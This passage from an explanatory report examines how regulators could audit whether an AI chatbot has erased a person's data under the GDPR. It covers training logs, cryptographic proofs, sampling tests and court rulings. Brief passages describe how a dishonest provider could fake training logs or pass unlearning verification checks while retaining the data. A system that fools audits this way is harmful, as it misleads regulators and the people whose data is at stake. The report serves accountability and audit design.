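Logs matter because of an argument in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022). Training changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of texts, and two different batches can change the weights in almost the same way. It may therefore be possible to reach practically the same weights with or without the reports about Markova.

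A company could leave its model untouched and claim that training without the reports would have produced the same model. Nobody could refute the claim from the weights alone. Thudi and his co-authors conclude that an outsider can audit only the procedure a company followed.

This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants proof that a document has no remaining influence. It matters less to Markova, who mainly wants to know what the model can reveal about her. The model's probabilities and sampled answers can be used to measure that, regardless of how its weights were produced. If the model states the charge, a claim that it could have learned to do so without the reports does not address her concern.

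If near-identical batches exist, a dishonest company could also write a training log that lists harmless texts in place of the reports. This is harder if the substitute batches must reproduce every number exactly. A log is more convincing if the company deposited a fingerprint of it with someone else during training, before it knew who would ask for erasure.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can be used to check a computation without seeing the data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer et al., 2022) proposes such a scheme for unlearning. The company first commits to a fixed collection of training data. It then produces a proof that the model was trained on that collection by an agreed procedure, and that the collection does not contain a particular record. Anyone can check the proof, and the other records stay secret.

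Proofs of erasure have been tested on regression models and small neural networks. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training it covers, so it is currently unrealistic to demand one for a training run that already costs tens of millions of dollars.

A valid proof would also leave some of Markova's questions open. It would show that one particular text is missing from the collection, but not that reworded reposts of it are missing. It could not show that the company has destroyed the old weights, because no calculation on the new model can reveal what is stored on another disk. The US Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders have the same weakness. In both cases, a regulator depends on inspections, the threat of penalties and the company's statements.

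Checks that take fewer resources are open to cheating. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Binchi Zhang and colleagues examined two common approaches, planting marked data and reproducing the recorded training, and found that a dishonest provider could pass either kind of check while keeping what the model had learned from the data it was supposed to erase. A regulator should therefore give less weight to tests that the company designs, runs and reports itself.

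### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit for Markova sends her name to the chatbot 120,000 times. If some answers mention theft and the company trains its next model on users' conversations, the new model could learn the charge from the audit. The company therefore has to keep the audit's questions and answers out of its training data. It should delete the answers that don't reveal the charge once the regulator has had a chance to check them, and keep only the totals and any leaks.

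Testing a model for one person's data may also expose other people's. For example, asking which nurses in Lyon have faced charges may reveal someone else's record. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that any attack on a model carries this risk, and say that enforcing one person's rights should not compromise the privacy of others. They also see a conflict with Article 11 of the GDPR, which they read as prohibiting a controller from processing additional information solely to identify someone.

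Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not obtain or process extra information just to identify a person so that it can comply with the regulation, but the article does not forbid it to do so. If the person supplies the information, the right to erasure applies again. Markova has given the company her name, her employers' names and the reports, so Article 11 should not prevent an audit limited to her. It is a better objection to a company searching its model for everyone it might contain. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation also favours narrow questions, which name her and describe her as a nurse in Lyon, over broad ones that could expose her colleagues.

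### Who should test

Markova knows the facts and can question the model without anyone's permission. If it leaks the information, she has useful evidence, but even a hundred clean answers are little evidence that the information is gone, and she cannot switch off a filter that might hide it. Grasshoff and colleagues note that people who can only question a model may wrongly conclude that it holds nothing about them.

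The company can run every test, and the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it also has the strongest interest in a good result. An independent auditor has less reason to overlook a failure, although this advantage is smaller if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Somebody also has to give the auditor Markova's confidential details. The regulator can legally demand access to data and equipment, but few authorities have the staff to design an audit for every complaint.

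A sensible division would have the regulator set the questions, the number of samples and the pass mark, and the company run the test and pay for it. The regulator could then put 3,000 randomly chosen questions to the chatbot through ordinary accounts, which the company cannot easily treat differently. If none of the answers revealed the charge, the leak rate would probably be below 0.1%. A sample of this size would not confirm a claimed rate of 1 in 40,000, but it would expose a company that had done nothing to remove the charge. Markova should be able to add her own questions, especially any that have revealed the charge before. Hiring an outside auditor to test the weights is worth the expense when many people have complained about the same model.

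### What companies' procedures look like

Even the best test is of little use if the company does not handle the erasure request properly. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations deal with erasure. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarises their findings. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 responded. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Seventeen authorities raised concerns about controllers that had no procedure for erasure requests, or had one that was incomplete or rarely reviewed.

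Some of the failings involved ordinary databases. Some controllers had trouble finding all the data about a person. Many left out backup copies without giving a reason, and one assumed that emails did not count. Others let people close an account but kept the data and treated the request as fulfilled. An organisation that cannot find a person's data in its own backups is unlikely to find it in a model's weights.

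The review relied mostly on questionnaires, and in some countries controllers could choose whether to respond, so actual compliance may be worse than it found. It also didn't focus on AI companies. About 70% of the controllers received fewer than ten requests a year, whereas a popular chatbot's operator could receive thousands. Two of the good practices the EDPB describes would still suit such an operator. Some controllers use software that automatically creates a record as proof of each deletion, and some test their staff with fake requests. A regulator could also send a chatbot company fake requests, about invented people whose details the regulator had placed on a website.

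According to Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026), members of an association called Algopolio brought a collective action in Milan, and the court ordered Google to change its procedure for answering delisting requests by 15 November 2026. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, which relies on the news agency ANSA, reports that the court found Google's "overly standardised, automated responses" did not adequately comply with the GDPR's rules on erasure and objection.

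*Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura* (D'Enrico, 2026) describes a ruling that requires Google to let applicants attach supporting documents and to give understandable, case-specific reasons for any refusal. Google faces a penalty of €20,000 a day for late compliance. It disagrees with the ruling and has announced an appeal. Its spokesman told Sky TG24 that dedicated teams examine each case carefully.

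The order governs how requests are handled and does not decide whether any particular link should disappear. Its reasoning applies at least as strongly to chatbots, where the person can see much less. Markova should be able to attach to her request both the answers that revealed the charge and the decision that ended the case. If the company refuses to change the weights, she needs to know whether it thinks they contain nothing about her or finds retraining too expensive, because she would challenge these reasons in different ways. If it grants the request, she cannot check a message that says only that it has "taken appropriate steps". The company should tell her whether it removed the reports from the training files, filtered the answers or changed the weights, which versions of the model this affects, and what leak rate it measured.

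The company doesn't need a person to write each individual reply. It could generate most of this information automatically from its own records, as long as the information is true of the recipient's case.

### What can be checked today

| Dimension | What an auditor can check today | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Link to her name | Whether answers to questions naming her reveal the charge | Leaks below the rate that the sample can detect |
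| Place in the system | Retrieval and answers, by testing; training files, from the company's records | Whether the weights keep any influence from the reports |
| Territory | Whether users in different countries get different answers | Products that other companies build on the model |
| Language | Any language in which the auditor can ask questions and grade answers | Languages that graders handle badly |
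| Wording | A sample of questions, and answers in any wording the grader understands | Questions nobody thought to ask |
| Inference | Whether single answers suggest the charge | Conclusions that a user draws from several answers or other sources |
| Copies | Versions on the company's own servers, from its records and by inspection | Downloaded weights and models built from them |

The most reliable checks test the answers users see. A regulator can limit how often the chatbot's answers leak material from the reports, and enforce that limit with figures that another tester can reproduce. It has no comparable way to measure whether the company has removed all influence of the reports from the weights. It would do better to order a step that leaves evidence, such as excluding the reports and their known reposts from the next training run, and then inspect the list of files the company used.
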